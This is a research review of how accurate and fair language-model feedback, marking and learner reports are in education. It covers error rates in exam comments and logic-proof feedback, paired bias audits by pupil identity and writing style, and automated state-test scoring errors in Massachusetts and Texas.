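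Some errors were easy to notice. The model invented birds and fish in a question about dogs and cats, and used English words in German sentences. Ten comments rejected a correct answer of 0.3021 euros, probably because the instructor's solution supplied to the model gave 30 cents.

Herklotz and colleagues worry more about convincing explanations of wrong ideas, which students are unlikely to notice. In 30 comments on a regression question, the model mistook a variable for the number of children in a household, when it recorded only whether there were any. If the coefficient for holiday spending is −200 euros, households with children spend 200 euros less on average than households without, however many children they have. A student who relied on the model's comment would conclude that spending falls by another 200 euros for each extra child. A student who already understood such variables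 might spot the mistake, but one still learning about them probably would not.

In another 14 comments, the explanation did not match the formula. They showed the short formula for chi-squared, a measure of association between two categories, but explained the steps of a longer method, which is also valid.

The most common mistake, made in 34 comments, was using an old table after the exam had introduced a new one. This mistake and the regression mistake account for 64 of the 167 faulty comments. An instructor could have found both by reading a few comments on each question before releasing the exam, but about 100 faulty comments would have remained, or 1.5 per student.

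In an end-of-course survey, 93% of students who had used the system rated its comments as rather or very useful. That rating may be fair for a set of 34 comments with two or three faulty ones, but it cannot show whether students noticed the faulty ones.

Herklotz and colleagues also did not set out to count unsupported claims. One comment they print tells a student who chose the mean and the median, but missed the mode, that they appear to have a basic understanding of measures of central tendency. This is a small claim of mastery based on one multiple-choice question, but the researchers include it to show how feedback varies, not as an error. Their 7% is therefore not directly comparable with the 23.5% that Jia and colleagues found for GPT-4.

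The exam used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, had a much lower error rate in a UK classroom trial. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the supervising tutors flagged factual errors in 5 of the 3,617 messages it drafted, or 0.1%. In one, the model asked a student to explain why the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to 3. If the student had written 3, as this correction suggests, the draft misreported the student's answer. Tutoring messages are often questions or hints, which make fewer claims that can be wrong than a comment explaining a mark.

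### Valid but unusual steps in logic proofs

In formal logic, a computer can list every valid next step in a proof, so researchers do not have to rely on a marker's opinion. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* to test seven models on 516 unfinished proofs from an American university course.

Suppose a student has to prove C from the premises A, "if A then B", and "if B then C". Deriving B is the best next step. Deriving "if not B then not A" is valid but brings the proof no closer to C. Deriving "not B" is an error. A good tutor would confirm the first step, accept the second while suggesting a shorter route, and correct the third.

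Each model first acted as the student, proposing a step and explaining it. It then labelled the step as optimal, a valid alternative or incorrect, and wrote two or three sentences of feedback. The researchers repeated this with three prompts that supplied different information about an expert's solution, which produced 10,836 pieces of feedback in total.

All seven models did very well on optimal steps, with F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.99. The table shows how often they made mistakes on other steps.

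| Model | Rejected a valid alternative | Accepted an incorrect step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.7% |
| o3 | 40.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.7% | 28.3% |
| Mistral Large | 26.3% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.8% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.1% | 6.5% |

A program that rejected 40% of steps at random would reject 40% of the valid alternatives and accept 60% of the incorrect steps. These two error rates would add up to 100% whatever share of steps it rejected. Llama's add up to 98% and Gemini's to 83%, so neither was good at telling valid alternatives from errors, although one looks strict and the other lenient. GPT-4.1 did best, with a total of 67%. Llama's figures are less certain because they include a category with fewer than 50 cases.

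Models may not need much logic to score near-perfectly on optimal steps. Every prompt included the expert's next step, so a model could confirm an optimal step by matching it to the expert's. Matching cannot show whether a different step is valid. Adding the expert's rule and premises to the prompt made almost no difference to the models' accuracy.

The written feedback had similar problems. Two of the researchers rated samples of it and gave the lowest scores for identifying errors and for telling students what to do next. In one example, the student claimed that "if B then not N" is the contrapositive of "if not B then not N". The contrapositive swaps the two parts and negates both, which gives "if N then B". The model praised the student's mistake, writing "Great job recognizing" the contrapositive.

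Having a second model review the feedback did not reliably help. When the original feedback missed an error, the reviewer often missed it too. *When Verification Hurts* (Yasir, Tithi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of logic feedback from the same laboratory, also found that a second check can pass errors on.

These error rates may not apply to real students, because each model judged steps it had proposed itself. A model that makes an invalid inference when acting as the student may well accept the same inference when acting as the tutor. The benchmark also counts a step as incorrect if the conclusion is valid but the student cites the wrong rule, which some teachers would treat more leniently. All seven models are old, and current ones are much better at formal reasoning.

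*DICE* (2026), a more recent paper on school mathematics, describes the same two errors in simulated sessions. SocraticLM, a tutoring model, told a student that a wrong answer was correct and asked three unnecessary questions after a right one. These are individual examples, so they do not show how common such errors are.

### Naming the misconception

Feedback can correctly identify a wrong answer but give the wrong reason for the student's mistake. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could name the misconception behind a wrong answer in mathematics. They used 922 conversations between students and human tutors. The tutors' diagnoses gave 546 different labels.

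The system works in three stages. A language model reads the question, the student's answer and the conversation, and writes a short diagnosis. A search program then finds the labels closest in meaning to the diagnosis, and a language model ranks them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when it had to choose directly from all 546 labels. Simple keyword matching was better at putting the tutor's label first.

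The three-stage system did better, but a diagnosis could be worded like the tutor's and still describe a different mistake. In one example about adding fractions, the model's diagnosis was that the student added the numerators and added the denominators. The tutor's was that the student forgot to change the numerators when finding equivalent fractions. For 1/3 + 1/4, the first mistake gives 2/7 and the second gives 2/12. A student who makes the second mistake already knows to look for a common denominator, so needs different help. The researchers use this example to show that fine-tuning made the model's wording more like a tutor's, but the model's diagnosis differed from the tutor's both before and after.

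Sometimes a student's answer fits both the tutor's diagnosis and the model's. One student gave 7² as 14. The tutor's label was that the student confused squaring with doubling, while the model's was that the student multiplied the base by the exponent. Asking for 7³ could help separate the two, because an answer of 21 would suggest that the model was right. In the printed conversation, the tutor explained the method and the student typed little more than "49" and "ok", which does not show which diagnosis was correct.

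Mitton and colleagues included only conversations in which the tutor put the chance of a misconception at 75% or 100%, so their test cannot show how often the system would attribute a misconception to a student who had only made a careless mistake. In the EduGraph experiments, models without the option to abstain often named a difficulty where there was none.

### Reports on a whole learner

A report on a learner combines many answers and often makes broader claims than a comment on one piece of work. In *LLMs as Educational Analysts*, Davalos, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write reports for teachers on fifth-graders' reading. Children read a passage and answered questions while a camera tracked their eyes. A statistical program sorted the children into four groups by measures such as reading speed and how much of the text they had looked at. GPT-4o then wrote the report from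 the groups, the test results and the teaching standards.

The printed example covers a passage about women's suffrage and names the groups "Steady Comprehenders", "Engaged but Inconsistent", "Advanced Readers" and "Emerging Comprehenders". It states that Student 164 "shows significant struggles across areas" and suggests intensive support. A teacher could check some claims, such as the 33% success rate on one question, against the test results. But a group name like "Advanced Readers" is a general statement about a child based on eye movements and answers for one passage.

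The groups were also not clearly separate. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which for each child is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the child's average distance from others in the same group, and b is the average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the child clearly belongs to the group, and 0 means the child is on the border. The average score was 0.16. For a child with that score, the other members of the group are only 16% closer than the next group, so small changes in the measurements could move the child to a different group. The researchers also report that most measures differed significantly between groups, but this is weak support because the program had used those measures to form the groups.

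Five teachers rated each section's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The section on the groups scored highest, at 4.2, while the recommendations scored 3.2. The teachers suggested following up unusual results with another assessment before any drastic intervention. A language model gave the reports an average of 4 for qualities such as clarity, relevance and use of evidence. The researchers do not report checking each claim against the children's data.

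A model's rating of feedback is a poor substitute for checking it against the student's work. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found that models tend to rate detailed feedback more highly than learners do. In several cases, the models justified their ratings with evidence they had not been given.

In a follow-up project, *Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction* (Davalos, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two teachers tried a chatbot that answered questions about the reading data. They found it helpful but worried that its answers might be factually unreliable, and asked for a way to check them. The researchers acknowledge that they mainly evaluated how usable and understandable the system seemed, not its effects on learning.

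In *A Study on Educational Data Analysis and Personalized Feedback Report Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write reports for pupils in two primary school classes in Shanghai. Their software first reduced each child's record to 34 yes-or-no tags, such as "Strong logical reasoning skills" and "Struggling with algebraic equations and functions". For the speed and accuracy tags, a success rate above 65% counted as adequate and one below 55% as struggling.

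With four answers, a child can score 50% or 75% but nothing in between, so one answer can change the tag from "struggling" to "adequate". A child whose true success rate is 60% should get neither tag. That child has a 48% chance of getting at least three answers right (4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴) and being tagged "adequate", and a 52% chance of being tagged "struggling". Longer records would reduce the problem, but GPT-4 receives the same tag whether the record is short or long, so it cannot adjust its wording accordingly.

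The evaluation consisted of a questionnaire for mathematics teachers. Asked whether the report accurately analysed students' strengths and challenges, the teachers gave a median score of 7.5 out of 10. This score reflects their opinion of the report's accuracy, and the researchers do not describe comparing the reports with the students' answers. The researchers also discarded 31 of the 63 questionnaires, 28 of them because they gave perfect scores that the researchers considered insincere.

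Errors can be harder to notice in clear writing. *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025) evaluated hints for 1,050 situations that students had reached in a logic tutor. Human experts rated the hints highly for consistency and clarity, but only 75% were accurate.

### Measuring false mastery claims

A search in December 2026 found no study that measures how often learner reports in actual use falsely claim that a student has mastered something. This is one of the main gaps in the evidence, because such claims can affect what a child is taught next. The error rates for exam comments and logic feedback can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because those studies checked statements about single answers or steps.

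Measuring the rate would require two checks. Teachers would see everything the model received and decide whether it supports each claim. The learners would then take a new test of the same skills to show whether the claims were true. Both checks are needed because the material the model received can support a false claim or fail to support a true one.

If about 5% of claims were false, researchers would need roughly 460 independent claims to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. In practice they would need more, because claims about the same child tend to be right or wrong together. They should report false claims of mastery separately from false claims of non-mastery, and give the number of errors per class as well as the percentage. With 12 mastery claims in each report, a 5% error rate would mean 18 false claims in a class of 30.

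## Audits that change the writing style or the student's identity

When a model marks one pupil lower than another, the cause may be weaker work, a less polished style or an assumption about the pupil. Ordinary school records don't separate these causes, so researchers use paired audits, in which a model judges the same work twice and only the wording or the stated identity changes. These audits have found that informal essays are clearly penalised and that comments change with the pupil's stated background. But the effects vary widely between models, and several audits don't show which pupils are worse off.

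### How a paired audit works

Suppose Maya has to explain how she adds 1/3 and 1/4. In one version she writes, "I change both fractions to twelfths, 4/12 and 3/12, and add them to get 7/12." In the other she writes, "u just make em both twelfths so its 4 n 3, thats 7/12." The mathematics is the same. If a model consistently gives the first version 9 out of 10 and the second 7, the difference must come from the wording. Over many such pairs, the bias is:

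bias = average of (mark for the original − mark for the altered version)

An identity audit changes a name or a description of the pupil in the prompt and keeps the work the same. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) changes only a document's filename, using the same approach as Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment with names on job applications. In such experiments, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than applicants with identical résumés and Black-sounding names, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit.

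Pairing removes differences between pupils but not the model's variation from run to run. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, gave ChatGPT the same third-grader's story twice. The story scored 1 out of 2 when the prompt described the writer as "White" and 0 when it described the writer as "Black". One pair cannot show whether the label caused the difference. Hardy offers the pair as an illustration and points out that a teacher, too, may generate only one response. A convincing audit needs many pairs and some repeated runs of an identical prompt.

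Researchers can also compare models' marks with human marks for each group of pupils. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier study of 880 English essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more lenient than the human raters towards all four groups, especially the German speakers. This method uses real writing, but researchers have to assume that the human marks are fair.

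### Why thin evidence may leave more room for bias

In theory, a label should matter most when a model has little other information about a pupil. Suppose a model started with a 50% probability of mastery for one group of children and 30% for another. With the guess and slip rates used for Maya earlier, three right answers would shrink this gap from 20 percentage points to less than 3. A wrong fourth answer, like Maya's, would widen it to 13 points, because the estimate depends more on the starting probability when the evidence is mixed.

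This is a hypothesis, because language models may not reason this way. None of the audits in this section varied the number of answers in a learner's record. The closest test is *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), which varied how precisely a prompt described an invented American student. Six models acted as school counsellors and gave 243,000 answers to questions about topics such as college plans and gifted programmes.

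The shortest descriptions contained only a label, such as "low-income", and the decision to make. Others added vague praise or criticism, or figures such as grades and attendance. The models had to choose one of four options by letter, with no option for insufficient information. The researchers then compared the choices for each labelled student with those for one called simply "a student".

On the four-point scale, the average gap was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures. For labels of social class, the gap fell from 0.31 when models had only the label to 0.08 when they also had average grades and attendance. In graduation planning, models given only the label rated low-income students 0.59 points below the unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 points above, a difference of almost one point between the two groups.

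These results support the hypothesis for descriptions of students, though not yet for short answer records. The averages ignore the direction of each gap, so they include some chance variation and would be above zero even for an unbiased model. Of 756 combinations of group, description and decision, 111 showed a statistically significant difference.

Concrete information did not always remove bias. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher than unlabelled ones when given average grades and attendance. Across the models, figures sometimes reversed a gap. After vague praise, the models blamed lack of effort more for immigrant students' difficulties than for the unlabelled student's, but when given average grades, they blamed it less. GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with a significant difference for only one of the 14 labels.

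### Penalties for informal and non-native writing

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether style affects marks when only content should count. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar and spelling mistakes, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers.

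Two open-weight models marked all the versions on a scale of 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language. The table shows how many marks the essays lost on average.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

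All six penalties were statistically significant, so the instruction to ignore style did not work reliably. Llama took about two marks off almost every informal essay. The effect size for this penalty (Cohen's d) was 4.25, where 0.8 usually counts as large. It was this high mainly because the losses varied little, and d here is the average loss divided by the spread of the losses.

Only one of the twelve comparisons in mathematics and programming was significant. Qwen took off 0.40 marks for non-native phrasing in mathematics, which may be a false positive given the number of comparisons. A model can check that 2x = 8 gives x = 4 however the student words it, whereas judging an argument requires more interpretation. These results may not extend to half-right explanations in mathematics, because the team scored all the answers between 7 and 10.

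The models agreed only weakly with the human scores, with correlations of 0.32 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. The study's design partly explains this, because the human scores covered a narrow range and every version of an answer kept the same score. The penalties do not depend on the human scores, so they are still good evidence that wording changed the marks. But the agreement is too weak to show that the models' marks for the polished essays were right.

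The researchers also wrote and scored all the answers themselves. Turning an essay into slang can make its argument less precise, and no independent marker checked whether that had happened. A stronger study would use real pupils' essays and have teachers mark both versions.

Comparing pieces in pairs, which worked well for marking children's writing, might increase this kind of bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated traits such as intelligence from tweets in African American English and standard American English. The gap between the dialects was wider when the models rated the tweets together than separately. This may not hold for schoolwork, but a school that uses paired comparisons could test for it.

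### Comments that change with a label

Early audits looked mainly at scores. Delikoura and colleagues describe one in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave lower scores to identical writing when the prompt mentioned a low-income background or an underperforming school. Later studies examined written feedback, which a label describing the student can change even if the score stays the same.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. They added one sentence about the student to the prompt, for example that the student was Black, was unmotivated or had a learning disability. For each description, they listed the 20 words that most distinguished the resulting feedback, then measured how much of the feedback those words made up.

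| Label | Share of these words without a label | Share with the label |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Pupils labelled as English learners received more comments on spelling, verbs and vocabulary, and fewer on evidence and reasoning. Feedback to pupils labelled as Hispanic also focused on correct English, though the essays were the same. A comment that assumes weak English because of an ethnic label is an unsupported claim about the learner. Feedback to pupils labelled as Black used "powerful" and "excellent" more often, and "unclear" and "evidence" less often.

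The table overstates the size of the changes. The researchers chose each word list from the same feedback in which they then counted the words, so some increase was almost certain. For race and gender, the lists for the two essay topics shared only 24% to 38% of their words, though many of the other words were near-synonyms. When the prompt gave only a name associated with a group, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

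In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) changed the gendered words in essays and measured how far the meaning of the feedback shifted in six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To guard against random variation, they also ran 300 unchanged essays again. Changing male words to female ones, such as "he" to "she", shifted the feedback in all six models, though the effects were fairly small (d between 0.26 and 0.29). The reverse change had no clear effect.

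Describing the pupil as a boy or a girl in the prompt changed the feedback from three of the six models. The effect ranged from small in GPT-5 mini (0.20) to very large in the older Llama 3 8B (1.19). This comparison did not isolate gender, because the boy was John from an all-boys school and the girl was Emily from an all-girls school.

A change in meaning is also not necessarily unfair, since feedback on an essay about cowgirls will mention cowgirls. The researchers report that GPT-4o mini used more language supporting independence for boys (28 expressions per 100 words) than for girls (27.1). But it used even less for pupils of unstated gender (25.5), so girls were not disadvantaged compared with that group.

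### Names in behaviour plans

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews children's media and technology, ran the best-known test of classroom products. In *AI Teacher Assistants Need Better Safety Measures* (2025), it announced its assessment of four assistants and rated such tools a moderate risk overall. The testers examined behaviour plans from two of the four, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini.

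Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media tested the tools with one prompt about a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. Common Sense Media ran the prompt 50 times with names typical of white Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans, with equal numbers of male and female names. It concluded that the behaviour plans for pupils with Black-sounding names were more punitive.

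In the published examples, Gemini's plan for Annie recommended consistent praise and calm, consistent responses to aggression. The plan for Lakeesha called for "immediate" responses, and Kareem's mentioned neither praise nor how to respond to aggression. These differences are plausible signs of bias, but an immediate response is not obviously harsher than a consistent one. Chalkbeat gives no rate of punitive recommendations and no model versions, so readers cannot judge how much of the difference was due to chance.

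Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the findings. Google nevertheless switched off its shortcut for generating behaviour strategies while it ran more tests. MagicSchool said it already tells teachers not to enter pupils' names.

Failed replications are common enough in this field to take seriously. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a study of hiring, lending and medical decisions with an analysis fixed in advance. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons between names was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking the model to rank applications instead of rating them affected the results about as much as changing the names did. The paper also cites evidence from 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group, such as a name and a direct statement, can lead to different conclusions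 about bias.

If the bias is real, a teacher would struggle to see it, because teachers usually generate one plan for one child. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Prothero (2025) that individual plans for pupils with Black-sounding names looked good, and that the differences appeared only across the whole sample.

Having a model check for bias may not help either. In *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents*, Arronte Alvarez and Fincham (2026) asked three leading models to classify tutoring conversations as stereotyped, counter-stereotyped or neutral. The models were right only 50% to 55% of the time. When they were wrong, their stated confidence averaged between 83% and 94%, depending on the model and how the researchers asked for it.

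Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use these tools to generate behaviour plans, progress reports or plans for pupils with disabilities. Its reason is that such documents should draw on many sources over a long time, but the tools work from limited information, which is a problem whatever the pupil's name.

### Telling useful adaptation from bias

Teachers are supposed to adapt to their pupils. A child who is new to English may need simpler wording, so different feedback can be a sign of good teaching. Counting changed words can't distinguish such adaptation from worse help, so an audit also has to measure whether the help was equally good.

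*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) scored five models as they tutored the same simulated pupil in conversations about mathematics, physics and chemistry. The prompt changed the pupil's gender, first language, immigration background or family income. A judging model, which the researchers checked against three people, recorded whether the tutor noticed mistakes, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, gave a usable next step and corrected the pupil in a suitable tone.

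The researchers measured each gap with a rank correlation, which is 0 when neither group received systematically better tutoring and 1 or −1 when one group always received better tutoring. The largest average gaps, ignoring direction, were between first-language groups in physics, at 0.28 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini. Gaps for gender and income were generally smaller.

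These figures show that tutoring quality was uneven, but not which pupils received worse tutoring, because they ignore the direction of the gaps. Chance also inflates them. GPT-5-mini tutored on only 150 physics questions, and with so few pairs even an unbiased tutor would show an average gap of about 0.08. The researchers' threshold for a meaningful gap was 0.10, so only the larger results for this model are convincing.

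Training a model specifically for tutoring did not remove the problem. Compared with the model it was built on, the tutoring model had smaller gaps in tone in chemistry and physics but larger gaps by first language in all three subjects.

The audits also disagree about which groups are most affected. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024), based on more than 17,000 explanations, found the largest biases for income and disability and the smallest for sex and race. Adamczyk and colleagues also found that social class had the strongest influence. A school would therefore need to test the product it uses with the groups it teaches.

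### Small differences and pass marks

An average difference of 0.3 marks out of 10 would not matter for most pupils, but it matters for those near a boundary. Suppose essay marks follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the pass mark is 5. About 25% of pupils fail. If a model takes 0.3 marks off every essay, the failure rate rises to 32%, so about seven pupils in every hundred fail because of the penalty.

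An audit can count how many decisions change when the writing style or the student's identity is changed. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) did a similar count for reviews of scientific papers. Changing the authors' stated university or credentials switched some papers between acceptance and rejection, even though the average effects looked minor. A school could count changed grades or mastery levels in the same way. It should count increases and decreases separately, since they can cancel out in an average.

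### Comparing models with biased teachers

Human markers also show bias. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white teachers, praised minority pupils' work more and criticised it less, partly because they feared appearing racist. The models' feedback to Black pupils followed a similar pattern. Such feedback can deprive pupils of useful criticism.

However, models' biases can differ from people's. Adamczyk and colleagues found lower expectations for low-income students in the models' responses, which matches research on teachers. But when given only a label for the student, the models rated African American girls' college prospects 0.37 points higher than the unlabelled student's, whereas earlier research had found that teachers underestimate such students.

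Both studies compared models with published findings about teachers, who had judged different work in different conditions. A fair comparison would use the same pairs for teachers and models, but show each teacher only one version of each piece so that the purpose was not obvious. The researchers could then compare the size of the bias as well as its direction. If a model proved less biased than the teachers on the same essays, that would support using it for those essays, but not for behaviour plans or mastery claims that nobody had tested.

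## Use in schools and harm to children

Most of the evidence so far comes from research datasets and simulated learners. In schools, machines already mark millions of pupils' answers each year, but the largest documented systems are older scoring programs, not language models. Language models reach pupils mainly through tools that teachers choose themselves. States publish test scores and let districts challenge them, which exposes errors, but nobody collects the mistakes in reports that teachers generate for individual children.

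### Systems in use

In its 2024 survey of teachers, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that about 36% had used AI in their work. About a quarter of these users had used it to mark or assess pupils' work, and about a quarter to review data on pupils' participation or performance. Each group makes up roughly 9% of all teachers. The figures cover AI of any kind, and use has probably grown since.

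More than 100,000 teachers use CoGrader, a commercial essay grader, according to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026). The company compared the grader's marks with official scores on 1,764 answers from Texas state tests and found them within one point 98.3% of the time. How impressive this is depends on the scale, because a program that gives every answer 1 point is always within one point if answers are worth 0 to 2 points. The figures do not show what kind of model does the marking.

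The AI company Legend.org is developing a more ambitious system, according to The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026). AI would make a first assessment of papers, recorded presentations and artwork, and the teacher would then choose the final grade. In July 2026, the company bought the Mastery Transcript Consortium, whose 400 schools replace A–F grades with records of progress on dozens of academic and "soft" skills, such as collaboration and critical thinking. It is not clear whether the system will use language models.

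State tests in Massachusetts and Rhode Island use an older kind of system, a scoring engine called Project Essay Grade. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* describes how it works. People first mark about 2,000 answers to each essay question. The program measures about 850 features of each answer, such as its length and spelling errors, and finds the combination that best predicts the human marks. It produces a score and a measure of confidence, but no comments.

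On answers outside its training set, the engine's weighted kappa with human marks ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, usually close to the agreement between two people. The largest shortfall was on a Grade 8 question, where kappa was 0.80 for the engine and 0.89 for two people, just within the permitted gap of 0.10.

Texas has used a scoring engine for open-ended answers since December 2023, with people reviewing about a quarter of scores. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that officials distinguish the engine from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not "learn" from one response to the next. This distinction is weak, because a language model that marks each answer in a separate request does not learn from one response to the next either.

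*CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes an automated scoring engine that gives one of the two marks for essays on the ACT, an American college entrance test. ClassCloud, an education newsletter, reported that an official in New Jersey said machines alone had marked about 90% of state-test essays the year before.

### Errors in Massachusetts

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that pupils' scores on the state test did not match their essays. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), one essay was off by one point and another by two. A third had scored 0 out of 7, and an assistant superintendent gave it a 6 when she marked it again.

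After the state learned of the problem, its testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored. The state counted about 1,400 wrong scores among 750,000 essays and blamed a temporary technical issue, which it said was resolved by early August. Families usually receive full reports in the fall. The state also reported an average of one or two affected pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

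A language model was probably not involved in this error, although news reports attributed it to AI. Massachusetts almost certainly used Project Essay Grade, as Rhode Island did, because the two states pool their pupils' answers for scoring. Massachusetts has not explained the fault in detail. ClassCloud reports that the assistant superintendent reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the program had penalised pupils for quoting the passage without quotation marks. If so, some of the errors followed a pattern that a temporary fault does not obviously explain.

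The state's own checks did not reveal the problem first. People also mark 10% of essays in Grades 3 to 8, according to the Massachusetts education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. A random 10% would have included about 140 of the faulty scores among 75,000 essays, and two markers would often differ by a point on those essays anyway.

The Rhode Island report describes a different arrangement, in which people mark the 10% of essays that the engine scores with the least confidence. It states that this design produces no pairs of human and machine marks to compare. Nobody would then routinely check an essay that the engine had confidently scored zero.

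### Rescoring in Texas

Texas districts can ask for a person to re-mark a pupil's answers. San Angelo LIVE! reports that requests on reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

The state points out that re-marking changed the scores of fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended answers. This is a minimum error rate, since most answers were never re-marked. The one-in-five figure is probably far above the overall error rate, because districts are likely to send in the scores that look most wrong.

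These corrections do not show that the engine was worse than people. People review only about a quarter of scores but had given the original score in 42% of the corrected cases, though they also receive the harder answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* found that the engine did poorly on the answers where its confidence was lowest, which the system sends to people. The agency judged the combined system accurate, reliable and fair. When superintendents suspected the engine of giving too many zeros, the agency blamed a new rubric, according to NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system, giving thousands of students zeros*.

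A wrong score can do harm before it is corrected. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that scores rose on 35% of the 5,420 tests Dallas sent for rescoring. Until the new results arrived, weeks after school ended, some students believed they had failed and might have to take a remedial class or miss sports. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out. Houston ISD posts strongest gains in Algebra I* (2026) notes that a low score cannot by itself hold a student back in Texas. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that scores rose for a quarter of pupils in Arlington's first rescored batch for Grades 3 to 8, but a problem at the state agency kept the new scores out of the school ratings.

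The Texas Education Agency has since introduced automatic rescoring of long answers when a pupil is within one point of the next performance level. This checks the cases where a small error would change a pupil's label, without a district having to request it. But a pupil whose good essay was wrongly given a zero may be too far below the boundary to qualify.

Some marking failures involve no AI. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 pupils had gained credit after experts reviewed short typed answers. A spokesperson gave "ferst" for "first" as an example of an answer that reviewers might accept. The state said its scoring engine had marked none of these answers.

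England's 2020 exam grades are another older case, though no language model was involved. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula based largely on each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. The formula lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could lose a grade for reasons unrelated to their own work. After protests, the government let pupils keep the teacher's grade if it was higher.

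### From a wrong judgement to harm

In the earlier example, a tutoring program could record mastery after Maya's third sum and never give her 1/3 + 1/4. It may then move her on to equations with fractions, which require her to add them. When she struggles, her teacher may look for the cause in the equations.

If the program wrongly records a weakness, Maya repeats sums she can already do and misses new work. In a school that groups children by attainment, she may also spend a year in a lower group. Béguin and Straat considered false mastery the worse error. That is reasonable when a false weakness leads to ten minutes of extra practice, but less so when it determines which class a child joins.

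When software misjudges a child's ability, the error can prevent its own correction. A child whom the software wrongly marks as having mastered a skill gets no more questions on it, and a child it wrongly marks as weak gets only easy ones. Neither child then produces the answers that would show the mistake.

Small error rates also affect many children when reports include many claims. In the earlier example, each report contains 12 mastery claims and the error rate is 5%. If the errors are independent, about 46% of children would receive a report with at least one false claim (1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46).

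A stored profile can also outlast its evidence or cause it to be counted twice. In the earlier example, Maya's four answers gave a probability of mastery of 0.81. If her next school receives both that estimate and the four answers, and its software starts from 0.81 and processes the same answers again, the estimate rises to 0.96. That is above the usual mastery threshold, though Maya has answered no new questions. A language model that reads last year's report alongside the answers behind it could make the same mistake. Recording the date, the number of answers and their source would make the mistake easier to avoid.

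### Effects on teachers' expectations

A label may also change what a teacher expects of a child, which may affect the child's progress. In an experiment reported in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at a Californian elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress, but they had actually chosen about a fifth of the pupils at random. A year later, these pupils' IQ scores had risen by 12.2 points on average, and the other pupils' scores by 8.4.

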